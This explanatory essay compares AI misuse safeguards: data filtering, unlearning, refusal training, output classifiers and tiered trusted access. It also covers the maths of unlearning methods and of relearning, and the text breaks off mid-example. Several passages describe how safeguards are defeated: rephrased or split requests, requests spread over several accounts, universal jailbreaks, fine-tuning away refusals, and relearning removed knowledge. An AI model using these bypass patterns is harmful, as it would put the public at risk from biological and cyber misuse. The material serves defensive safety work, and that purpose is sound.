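# Choosing between weight edits, refusal training and output filters in deployed AI systems

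## The three kinds of safeguard and where each one sits

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies put these models into chat apps, coding tools and customer-service products. A model that helps a student revise virology could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. A safeguard is a measure that prevents the harmful use while keeping the ordinary one.

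Companies can choose from three main kinds of safeguard. Weight-level removal is meant to produce a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The developer either keeps the material out of the training data (pretraining data filtering) or alters a finished model so that it loses that knowledge (unlearning). Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline, or to help only as far as policy allows (a safe completion). Classifiers are separate automated checks that label a request, an answer or both, and can trigger a block. An output filter is a classifier or simple rule that acts on what the model has written.

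Documents use different names for these safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, calls the three "capability limitation", "behavioral alignment" and "detection and intervention". "Unlearning" is a more confusing term, and experts disagreed about its meaning at a meeting of researchers and data-protection regulators summarised in Gray and Smith's *Technologist Roundtable* (2025). The strict definition covers only retraining a model without the unwanted data or altering its weights, while the loose one also includes filters that only suppress the output. The strict definition is more useful for choosing a safeguard, because a filter removes nothing from the model.

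### The path of one request

Most providers would forbid a user's question about how to alter a bird-flu virus so that it spreads through the air between mammals. Such a question moves through a typical hosted product as follows.

1. Input check. A classifier scores the question. If the score is too high, the deployer (whoever offers the model to users) blocks the request or sends it somewhere else.
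2. System prompt. The deployer's software puts standing instructions in front of the question, such as what the product is for and which subjects to leave alone. A deployer can rewrite them quickly, which makes them a common first repair when something goes wrong.
3. The model. Software cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights, billions of numbers that training has set, turn those tokens into activations: intermediate numbers that the model computes afresh for each text. From the activations comes a prediction of the next token. The software appends that token and runs the model again.
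4. Output check. A classifier scores the answer, either while it grows or once a stretch of it is complete.
5. The user sees whatever is left.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system from Anthropic, which checks both the input and the output. The output classifier checks the answer as it streams out, and the input classifier also catches attempts to get around the output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version with "exchange" classifiers, which score the answer together with the question. This helps catch harmful answers that look harmless on their own.

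Removal and refusal training don't appear as separate steps because they happen earlier. A developer first pretrains a model on a huge body of text, and data filtering is applied to that text before pretraining. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights again. Refusal training and most unlearning methods belong to this later stage. By the time the bird-flu question arrives, both safeguards are properties of the weights at step 3, so neither is a separate component that can be switched off.

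### What stops the question, and what remains if that fails

Suppose first that refusal training is the only protection. The model writes that it can't help, or explains in general terms why health authorities watch for such mutations but leaves out the method. Developers get this behaviour by fine-tuning on examples of good refusals, or by rewarding the answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Neither technique removes the model's knowledge of virology. According to Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities alone. A jailbreak, an input designed to get past safeguards, can therefore still draw out that knowledge. The user might rephrase the question, break it into steps or bury it in a different context. If this works, the model answers with its full capability. Somebody who can fine-tune the model can also undo the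 refusals with a little harmful training.

Now suppose the model has no refusal training and the deployer relies on classifiers. If the input classifier catches the question, the model never answers it. If the classifier misses it, perhaps because the user has split the request into innocent-looking parts or spread it over several accounts, the model writes the full answer, and only the output filter can keep it from the user. The deployer can hold the text until the filter has checked it, so that the user sees none of a blocked answer, or stream it, in which case the user may see the opening lines before the filter blocks the rest.

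A classifier can sit entirely outside the model, as Anthropic's 2026 line-up shows. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two products have the same weights, so the weights behind Fable 5 have the same virology capabilities as Mythos 5. Fable 5, which is for general use, has extra classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners and has the relevant classifiers lifted.

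When a classifier fires, the system can also send the request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback of this kind, in which requests that trigger a biology classifier go to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. In Anthropic's own apps, this happens automatically and the user is notified. Companies that connect their software through the API get a block and a stated reason by default, but can opt in to the fallback. Opus 5 is also protected, because Anthropic keeps older classifiers on all its recent frontier models to block harmful chemical and biological uses.

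If the developer has kept the relevant papers out of the training data, and the model cannot work out the method from the biology it did learn, no rewording of the request will produce the method. Removal is then a stronger safeguard than refusal training or an output filter. Without refusal training, though, the model may still attempt an answer and get it wrong.

A model whose weights lack certain knowledge can still use it if a user pastes in a paper or a search tool fetches one. *UnUnlearning* (2024) takes its title from this problem and concludes that even perfect unlearning would leave a need for content filters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of pretraining data filtering, confirms that models without the internal knowledge can use it when a passage supplies it. It also points out that a person with the search tool could have read the passage without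 any model. That is a fair reply when the secret is a single published fact, but a weaker one for a long project in which the model's contribution is to combine and troubleshoot many sources. A provider could also use this property to its advantage by keeping a database of sensitive knowledge separate from the model and connecting it only for users it trusts.

Fine-tuning on the missing material is the other way to put knowledge back, and it is open to anyone who holds the weights.

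Developers stack these safeguards because they fail in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors as increasingly common. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, each covering some of the holes in the others. The approach depends on the layers having what Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls "uncorrelated failure modes". In a hypothetical case, one disguised request in ten gets past the input classifier and one in ten gets past the model's refusals. If the two failures are independent, one in a hundred gets past both, but if the same disguises work on both, one in ten does. It therefore helps to know what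 each layer does by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers, and describes them as measuring one layer only.

### Cases that sit on the border

Activation probes look as if they belong inside the model. They are classifiers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the kind that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. For each token j in a request of n tokens, the model computes a list of activations xⱼ at some middle layer. The simplest probe multiplies each list by a learned list of weights w and averages the results:

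f = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

A standard function converts f plus a constant into a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the request if the score passes a threshold. Training adjusts the probe's few parameters and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model already computes the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such a probe with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's input and output. The paper's probe scores every token and can raise an alarm in the middle of an answer. A probe's owner needs access to the model's activations and generally has to retrain the probe for each new version of the model.

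Steering vectors are harder to place. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes the basic operation, which adds a vector λr to the activations h at a chosen layer while the model runs. Here r is a "refusal direction" and λ sets the strength. To find r, researchers take the average activations for prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average for prompts that it answers. Adding r pushes the model towards declining the bird-flu question. The weights don't change, so the operator can turn steering on or off for each request, as with a classifier. Unlike a classifier, steering doesn't label the request, and the model keeps the knowledge, as it does after refusal training. Operators also use steering vectors for purposes unrelated to refusal, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) deals with the harm this can do to a model's safety.

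Real products mix the categories further. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that add instructions to the system prompt when they detect a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, then let the model continue. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk. In both cases a detector outside the model changes how the model behaves. For a short time in June 2026, a safeguard against using Fable 5 to build rival models modified the model's capabilities at run time. Anthropic then replaced this safeguard with an ordinary classifier and fallback.

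### What each deployer can change

The choice depends largely on who deploys the model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes model-level safeguards, which modify the model's parameters, from system-level safeguards, which monitor or restrict inputs and outputs without changing the parameters. A company that rents a model through an API works almost entirely at the system level, while a host of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, can work at both levels.

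| Part of the system | Developer of a closed model | Company using its API | Host of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Selects and filters it | No control | No control: the weights arrive finished |
| Weights | Unlearning, refusal training, any other fine-tuning | Only such fine-tuning as the developer offers, on data the developer may screen | Any unlearning or fine-tuning it can afford |
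| Activations | Probes and steering | Normally no access | Probes and steering |
| System prompt | Writes it for its own apps | Writes it for its own product | Writes it |
| Classifiers on text | Builds them and sets the thresholds | Adds its own; the developer's stay on unless trusted access loosens them | Must supply its own |
| Response to a block | Sets the default | Retries, or picks a fallback where the developer offers one | Decides freely |

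The safeguards in the host's column cover only the host's own service. Anyone else can download the same weights, leave out the classifiers and fine-tune the refusals away, and the original developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat arbitrary modification by outsiders as the defining problem of open-weight safety. For the same reason, removing a capability from the weights matters more for open-weight models than for models behind an API.

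### Five criteria for comparing them

Researchers tend to compare safeguards on whatever they can count. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), for example, sets eleven defences side by side and includes over-refusal and the number of tokens that each one consumes. A deployer has to answer for more than that, and five criteria cover most of it:

- Cost: the money and computing that a safeguard takes, in training and on every request, plus the legitimate work lost when a classifier stops a permitted request (a false block) or the model itself declines one (over-refusal).
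- Delay: the extra time a user waits because of the safeguard.
- Auditability: how well the deployer, or an outsider, can establish what the safeguard did in a given case and why.
- Speed of update: the time from discovering a gap, or changing the policy, to having the correction in service.
- Robustness: how well the safeguard holds against people who are trying to defeat it, whether by jailbreaks, by supplying missing knowledge or by altering the weights.

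## Deciding what to block and for whom

The work starts with a written policy on which requests to block, because a deployer can't count false blocks without one. Any mistakes in the policy carry over to the safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, builds the training data for its biology classifier from written rules that separate blocked content from allowed content.

Rules about what to block are hard to write for biology because weapons work and medical work share many steps. A laboratory that makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A poisoner might have asked how to purify those components in the same words as the scientists, for whom the question would have been routine.

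### Three categories and a margin

Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 sorts biology requests into three groups. A question about making bird flu spread through the air is clearly harmful. Much of virology, toxicology and molecular design is dual-use, meaning the same answer could serve a good or a bad purpose. A student's question about how vaccines work is clearly benign. OpenAI uses nearly the same scheme for GPT-6 Astra and labels its biology test prompts severe, dual-use and benign.

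Fable 5's classifier blocks harmful and dual-use requests, along with some that are very likely benign. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions near a boundary, so moving the boundary into benign territory lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more innocent ones. The developer accepts these false blocks in advance.

A short calculation shows why a developer might accept a lot of them. Let h be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

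h × M > (1 − h) × F, or equivalently h > F / (F + M)

If answering a harmful request does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking an innocent one, the deployer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. That includes a request that is 99.9% likely to be innocent. The weakness of this rule is that the ratio has to be guessed, because nobody can measure the harm of contributing to a biological attack. A large enough guess justifies blocking the whole subject.

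Anthropic came close to that in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Its main defence was that a precise classifier takes a long time to develop, and waiting for one would have kept the model from everybody, including programmers, for weeks or months. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards on all subjects together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist's sessions would have triggered them most of the time. In August, Anthropic reduced how much biology it blocked, but it continued to block professional virology and drug development.

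A developer can also reduce false blocks by changing what its policy allows, without improving the classifier. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributed part of the drop to a new rule that lets users have the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. Anyone comparing such figures between releases has to check whether the rules changed.

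### Who the attacker is

How much to block, and how hard the block should be to bypass, depends on who the developer expects to attack. A threat model describes who these attackers are, what they want and which steps they can't manage alone.

OpenAI uses two capability levels for biology. At the High level, the attacker is a novice who wants to produce a known pathogen, and at the Critical level, an expert who wants to create a new one. For the High level, OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It used them to derive a "weaponization lifecycle" and tests its safeguards against it. OpenAI keeps the scenarios private because a list of the steps where attackers get stuck would be useful to attackers.

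Given this threat model, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice will run into trouble at several of them. OpenAI hypothesizes that the novice would need repeated advice tailored to each problem, because general information won't fix a failed experiment. Each request is another chance for the model to refuse, for a classifier to block or for OpenAI to ban the account. OpenAI therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create enough friction over the whole attempt.

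Some invented numbers show how much depends on the repetition. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b. The chance of getting one answer before a ban is

s = p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

and the chance of getting k answers is s multiplied by itself k times. With p = 0.1 and b = 0.2, s is about 0.36. Someone who needs one answer gets it more than a third of the time, while someone who needs ten succeeds about once in 30,000 tries. The same leaky safeguard is poor protection in one case and very good protection in the other.

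The argument fails if one answer is enough. An expert who has solved every other problem may be stuck on a single step. In cybersecurity, one task can produce a working exploit. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, a browser's source code and standard research tools, but no ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working exploit chain for a build that lacked some of the browser's production defences, and after 12 more it had one for the official release. A user who got a single session like that past the safeguards would need nothing further. OpenAI's cyber threat model prioritises jailbreaks that work across many tasks, but it also covers a one-off failure that enables an important step in a severe attack.

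Having to succeed repeatedly also does little to stop an attacker with a universal jailbreak, because the attempts are no longer independent. Once the attacker has found a method that works nine times in ten, the chance of getting ten answers in the example rises to about 80%. Bans are much less effective if the attacker can open a new account and continue with the answers already collected. OpenAI's cyber threat model includes users who spread individually permitted steps over several sessions, accounts and products. An attacker could also use another company's model for the easy steps and Astra only for the hard one.

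Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, so it too aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Catching them requires looking across many requests, which is one reason Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business customers lose some privacy as a result.

Developers may also need to plan for expert attackers rather than novices. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of bioweapons questions. It said it went further with Fable 5 because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work. Its example is the adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. Without specific training for the task, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the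 assembly of the virus's shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and an expert would phrase the request as ordinary drug research, so a filter that looks for recipes would miss it.

Anthropic recently blocked users because their work could have supported a biological weapons programme, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. Gounder (2026), a physician, puts the number of cases at five in the commentary *Anthropic report*. This doesn't prove that a weapons programme existed, but the users were trained scientists, so a threat model built around novices would fit them badly.

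### What to do with a flagged request

A flat refusal reveals the least information, but it gives innocent users no help. If every block ends in a flat refusal, a broader safety margin leaves more of those users without help.

A partial answer works when the dangerous part can be separated from the rest, as with the bird-flu question, but it works badly for laboratory troubleshooting, where the useful detail is usually also the dangerous one. OpenAI restricts some biological requests for ordinary users, including troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment and improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. A professional who asked for either would get little from an answer limited to the harmless parts.

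Falling back to a weaker model lowers F, the loss from a false block in the calculation above, which makes a wider margin easier to justify. A fallback suits harms that depend on the model's skill, and the deployer has to choose the substitute separately for each subject. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 as the current substitute for biology and the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no substitute.

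A count of fallbacks doesn't capture all the ways they annoy people. After a fallback, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the user does, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so a user can lose the stronger model because of text somebody else wrote.

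OpenAI's friction argument depends on restricting accounts in response to patterns of requests. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, tighten its blocking, cut off advanced biology or cyber help, or ban it. It can also prompt the user to apply for trusted access, a sensible option for a security researcher who keeps hitting the filter. OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is coarse and will catch some defenders. The problem is worse on the API, where one account may belong to a company with thousands of customers. The company can tag its traffic with an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without disrupting the product for everyone else.

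Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology classifier stops. The charge is a small deterrent meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but honest users whose questions fall in the safety margin also pay it.

### The same weights for different users

None of these responses helps the vaccine researcher, who needs a complete answer from the strongest model. Reading the request more carefully won't help much either if an attacker would phrase it the same way. The deployer needs information from outside the conversation about who is asking. Trusted access programmes get this information by checking users, then loosen the safeguards on the accounts of those who pass.

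Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, show that a developer can block different subjects for different users. At launch, Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software, access to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned the reverse for selected biologists, lifting the biology and chemistry safeguards and keeping the cyber ones. A virologist could then get help with viruses without also getting help with hacking.

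The arrangement has continued beyond the first pair of models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. On a benchmark of agentic scientific research, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. This gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance in general scientific work. The reduction is far larger in professional biology, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for it.

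Access has also become more finely graded. The standard versions of Anthropic's models block most cyber work, but in October Anthropic announced three tiers of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The programme covers the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

OpenAI's Astra system card compares task completion with and without Daybreak Blue, the company's trusted access tier for defensive security work. Under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On cyber red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Completion reached 100% on tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.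 For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, completion rose from 5% to 90% on exploit creation and from 8% to 66% on red-teaming.

Astra's skill is the same in both conditions, so the increase measures how much the standard safeguards hold back. A separate evaluation tests the tier's limits with arbitrary cyber requests. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them, even with Daybreak Blue switched on. Trusted users get much more help with a defined set of defensive tasks, but most requests outside that set are still blocked.

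These are completion rates for authorised kinds of work, but a thief who logs in with a defender's account also gets the model with the 92% completion rate. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities in its threat model, and individual members who don't turn on its Advanced Account Security get only standard access. OpenAI also opened the tier slowly. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with Daybreak Blue to follow, and warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

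### Conditions for life scientists

OpenAI sets stricter entry rules for biologists than for security researchers. Individuals can verify their identity and apply for its cyber programme, but its Trusted Access for Biology Research is for organisations. OpenAI verifies the institution and reviews the intended use. It continues monitoring after admission and still blocks the most dangerous categories. The help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access limited to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and lists biosafety and security controls among the factors considered.

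Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. In September 2026, as R&D World reported, the programme was open by invitation to selected US organisations, and Anthropic had developed it with the US government. By the time Mythos 5.2 was released, researchers could apply, though access still went to vetted organisations. The 30-day data retention also applies to these organisations by default.

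Institutional checks make sense for biology, since an institution has a biosafety committee and a laboratory that somebody can inspect. They leave out independent researchers and probably many small laboratories, who are limited to the public version even if their work is harmless. They also don't rule out misuse. The users in the cases Anthropic reported were scientists, and a professional qualification is weak evidence of what its holder intends, so developers have good reason to keep monitoring people after admitting them.

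Deployers also have to check a user's authorisation outside the chat. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverified claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. If users could move up an access tier by writing "I work at a vaccine laboratory", attackers would write it too. A deployer should attach the tier to the account, so that nothing in the conversation can change it.

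### Why removal makes tiers harder

Classifiers work well for tiered access. When a request arrives, the deployer's software looks up the account and applies the classifiers for its tier, without changing the model. The deployer can therefore admit a laboratory to a tier and remove it the same day.

Trained refusals are harder to lift for trusted users because they are built into the model's weights, so they still apply in the trusted tier. A developer can address this by training the model to work with more than one boundary. OpenAI uses Astra's switchable boundary to tighten the rules for suspicious users, but the same technique could in principle loosen them for verified users.

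If the developer has kept certain virology out of the weights, the model lacks it for the vaccine laboratory and the attacker alike, and no account setting can restore it. To serve the laboratory, the developer needs either a second model that has the knowledge or a component that it can attach for trusted users, such as the separate database mentioned earlier. A second model means more training, more testing and another set of weights to run, and the developer still has to guard the version that has the knowledge.

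Removing knowledge from a model costs more, but an attacker who gets past the model's safeguards still has to find that knowledge elsewhere. An attacker who gets past Fable's classifiers, by contrast, reaches the full abilities of Mythos. Removal is therefore easiest to justify for knowledge that even well-vetted customers should not get from the model. Dual-use biology is a poor candidate for removal if the developer wants to serve vaccine laboratories with the same weights.

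## Removing knowledge from the model's weights

A developer can remove a subject from a model by filtering the training data, by steering whatever the model learns about the subject into a few parameters and deleting them at the end of training, or by unlearning it afterwards. Unlearning takes much less compute than the other two because it doesn't require training a new model, but the knowledge comes back more easily.

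Most researchers use WMDP to measure how much of the removed knowledge remains in a model. WMDP is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers check whether the removal damaged anything else with general exams such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They then fine-tune the altered model and see how far the WMDP score recovers, which they call relearning.

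O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model can score far above chance (25%) without knowing any virology. They removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering means scoring every document, dropping the dangerous ones and training on the rest. A pretraining set holds hundreds of millions of documents, so scoring each one must take very little computing. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, and a plain text search then let through every document with fewer than two of those terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier, fine-tuned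 on about 198,000 labelled examples, checked the rest and kept the harmless ones. The classifier needed 0.83% as much computing as training the model did, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the main stage of training, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, 8.4% of the total. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's precision at 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

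The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning on biothreat-related papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles left them unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that fine-tunes a model so that its activations become scrambled on dangerous text.

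This is the best evidence for removal so far, but it comes from weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public WMDP biology questions, and current open-weight models score around 80%.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect from a similar test. The researchers trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure it against the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce performance on general knowledge, prose or code. But the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that its score could not fall far, and the researchers left relearning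 to future work.

Chen and colleagues' experience with choosing a filter may be more useful than their headline number. They compared several classifiers on synthetic documents, and a large model with a written policy in its prompt did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining set, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier and had the large model check what it flagged. The second check made the results worse, and models trained on that data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. If so, a developer can't fully trust a filter until it has trained a model on the filtered data, which is expensive.

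Mild filtering of training data may have no effect. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in 2025, it cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but it wasn't. Repetition is a likely reason, since if ten papers describe a technique, a model trained on five of them still learns it.

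Filtering whole documents is also imprecise, because a page about cell biology may contain one paragraph about a drug, and the filter must keep or remove the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and chose medicine as the subject to remove, since models that small have no dangerous abilities. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens, then either kept those tokens in the input without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

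In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the largest model trained with placeholders was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which counters the common worry that a model has to know a subject to recognise what it should decline.

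Filtering needs only a modest set of labelled examples, covering the subject and harmless related topics, and the filter takes little compute to run. Correcting a mistake takes far more, because the model has to be retrained. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train. A developer that finds a gap in its filter after such a run will probably leave it unfixed until the next model.

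### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model and a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject. Most methods also use a "retain set" of ordinary text that the model should still handle well.

The oldest method runs training backwards. Normal training raises π(x), the probability that the model gives to a text x. Gradient ascent lowers it for texts in the forget set by minimising

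L = average of log π(x) over the forget set

Because log π(x) has no lower limit, the model can always reduce the loss further by making x less likely, and after a while it gets worse at everything.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adds a brake. It borrows a loss from preference training, where a model learns to favour one answer over another, and treats every text in the forget set as the answer to avoid:

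L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log r), where r = π(x) / π₀(x)

Here π₀ is the original model, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. Differentiating the loss shows that each text changes the weights as it would in gradient ascent, but with the update multiplied by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). At the start, r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the model has become ten times less likely to write the text, so texts that the model has mostly forgotten have little further effect on the weights.

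Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the activations instead of the output. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, then fine-tunes the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens

In this formula, h(t) is the model's activation for token t, and h₀(t) is that activation before unlearning. The forgetting part moves the activations for dangerous text towards a meaningless point, so that later layers get no useful information from them. The retaining part keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. The numbers c and α set the strength of each part.

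*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares nine unlearning methods on three current open-weight models. The table gives the biology results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | MMLU | GSM8K | WMDP biology after more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
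| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | Left out: the model had collapsed |
| NPO | 76.4% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model. NPO lowered the general knowledge score by about as many points as the dangerous biology score. RMU's results look excellent until the last column, which shows that most of the dangerous biology knowledge came back after extra fine-tuning. That fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material. Since the fine-tuning data didn't teach the biology, most of it must still have been in the weights, and RMU had only blocked access to it.

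Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along thousands of others. They found that unlearning mostly moves activations along the few big directions, and that relearning pushes back along the same ones. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along a direction with variance σ² after T steps is roughly

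1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where c is a constant. If an attack runs long enough to make c·σ²·T equal to 3 for a big direction, it reverses 95% of the change there. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses 3%.

Their remedy is to subtract the big directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that the changes fall in the remaining directions, where they are hard to reverse. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by unlearning a set of cybersecurity facts, fine-tuning on 80% of them and checking whether the other 20% returned. With plain RMU, the score fell from 57.6% to 28.7% after unlearning and rose to 54.6% after fine-tuning. With the best new combination, it fell to 25.9% and rose only to 31.6%. MMLU dropped slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%. Adding the remedy to RMU alone made almost no difference (28.8%, then 53.9%). The large improvement depends on combining it with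 a different base method and an earlier technique that strips big directions from the training gradients.

A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything, which would make it useless to a customer who wants to fine-tune it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to how developers train the defence. They simulate an attacker's fine-tuning, then penalise the model for any drift from its earlier behaviour on ordinary text, even though some drift is a normal result of learning. The paper's method applies the same simulated fine-tuning to an undefended copy and penalises only the difference between the two models. Recovery of the deleted facts fell by about 30 percentage points on average, while accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5. The tests mostly concerned made-up authors and similar facts, so it is unclear how well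 the method would work for virology.

Suppressing an answer also does little to stop a model from learning it when an attacker supplies the knowledge in fine-tuning. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning methods as a precaution to a small model that had never seen facts about certain fictional authors, then fine-tuned it on those facts. The model's score for how much of the text it could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO. The researchers propose pushing the relevant units into a range where training signals hardly pass through them, which protected the model better than ordinary unlearning did.

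### Why cheap unlearning can't match retraining

The ideal result of unlearning is retrain equivalence, meaning that the model behaves as if the forget set had never been in the training data. Retraining from scratch without the forget set achieves this by definition, but it requires repeating the whole training run. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods that use only the forget set can't achieve it in general, because the result depends on the order in which the model learned things.

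A one-parameter example shows the mechanism. Suppose a model predicts y as θx, and two developers train it on the same datasets in opposite orders. They end up with slightly different values of θ. Both now run gradient ascent on the same example, with step size η:

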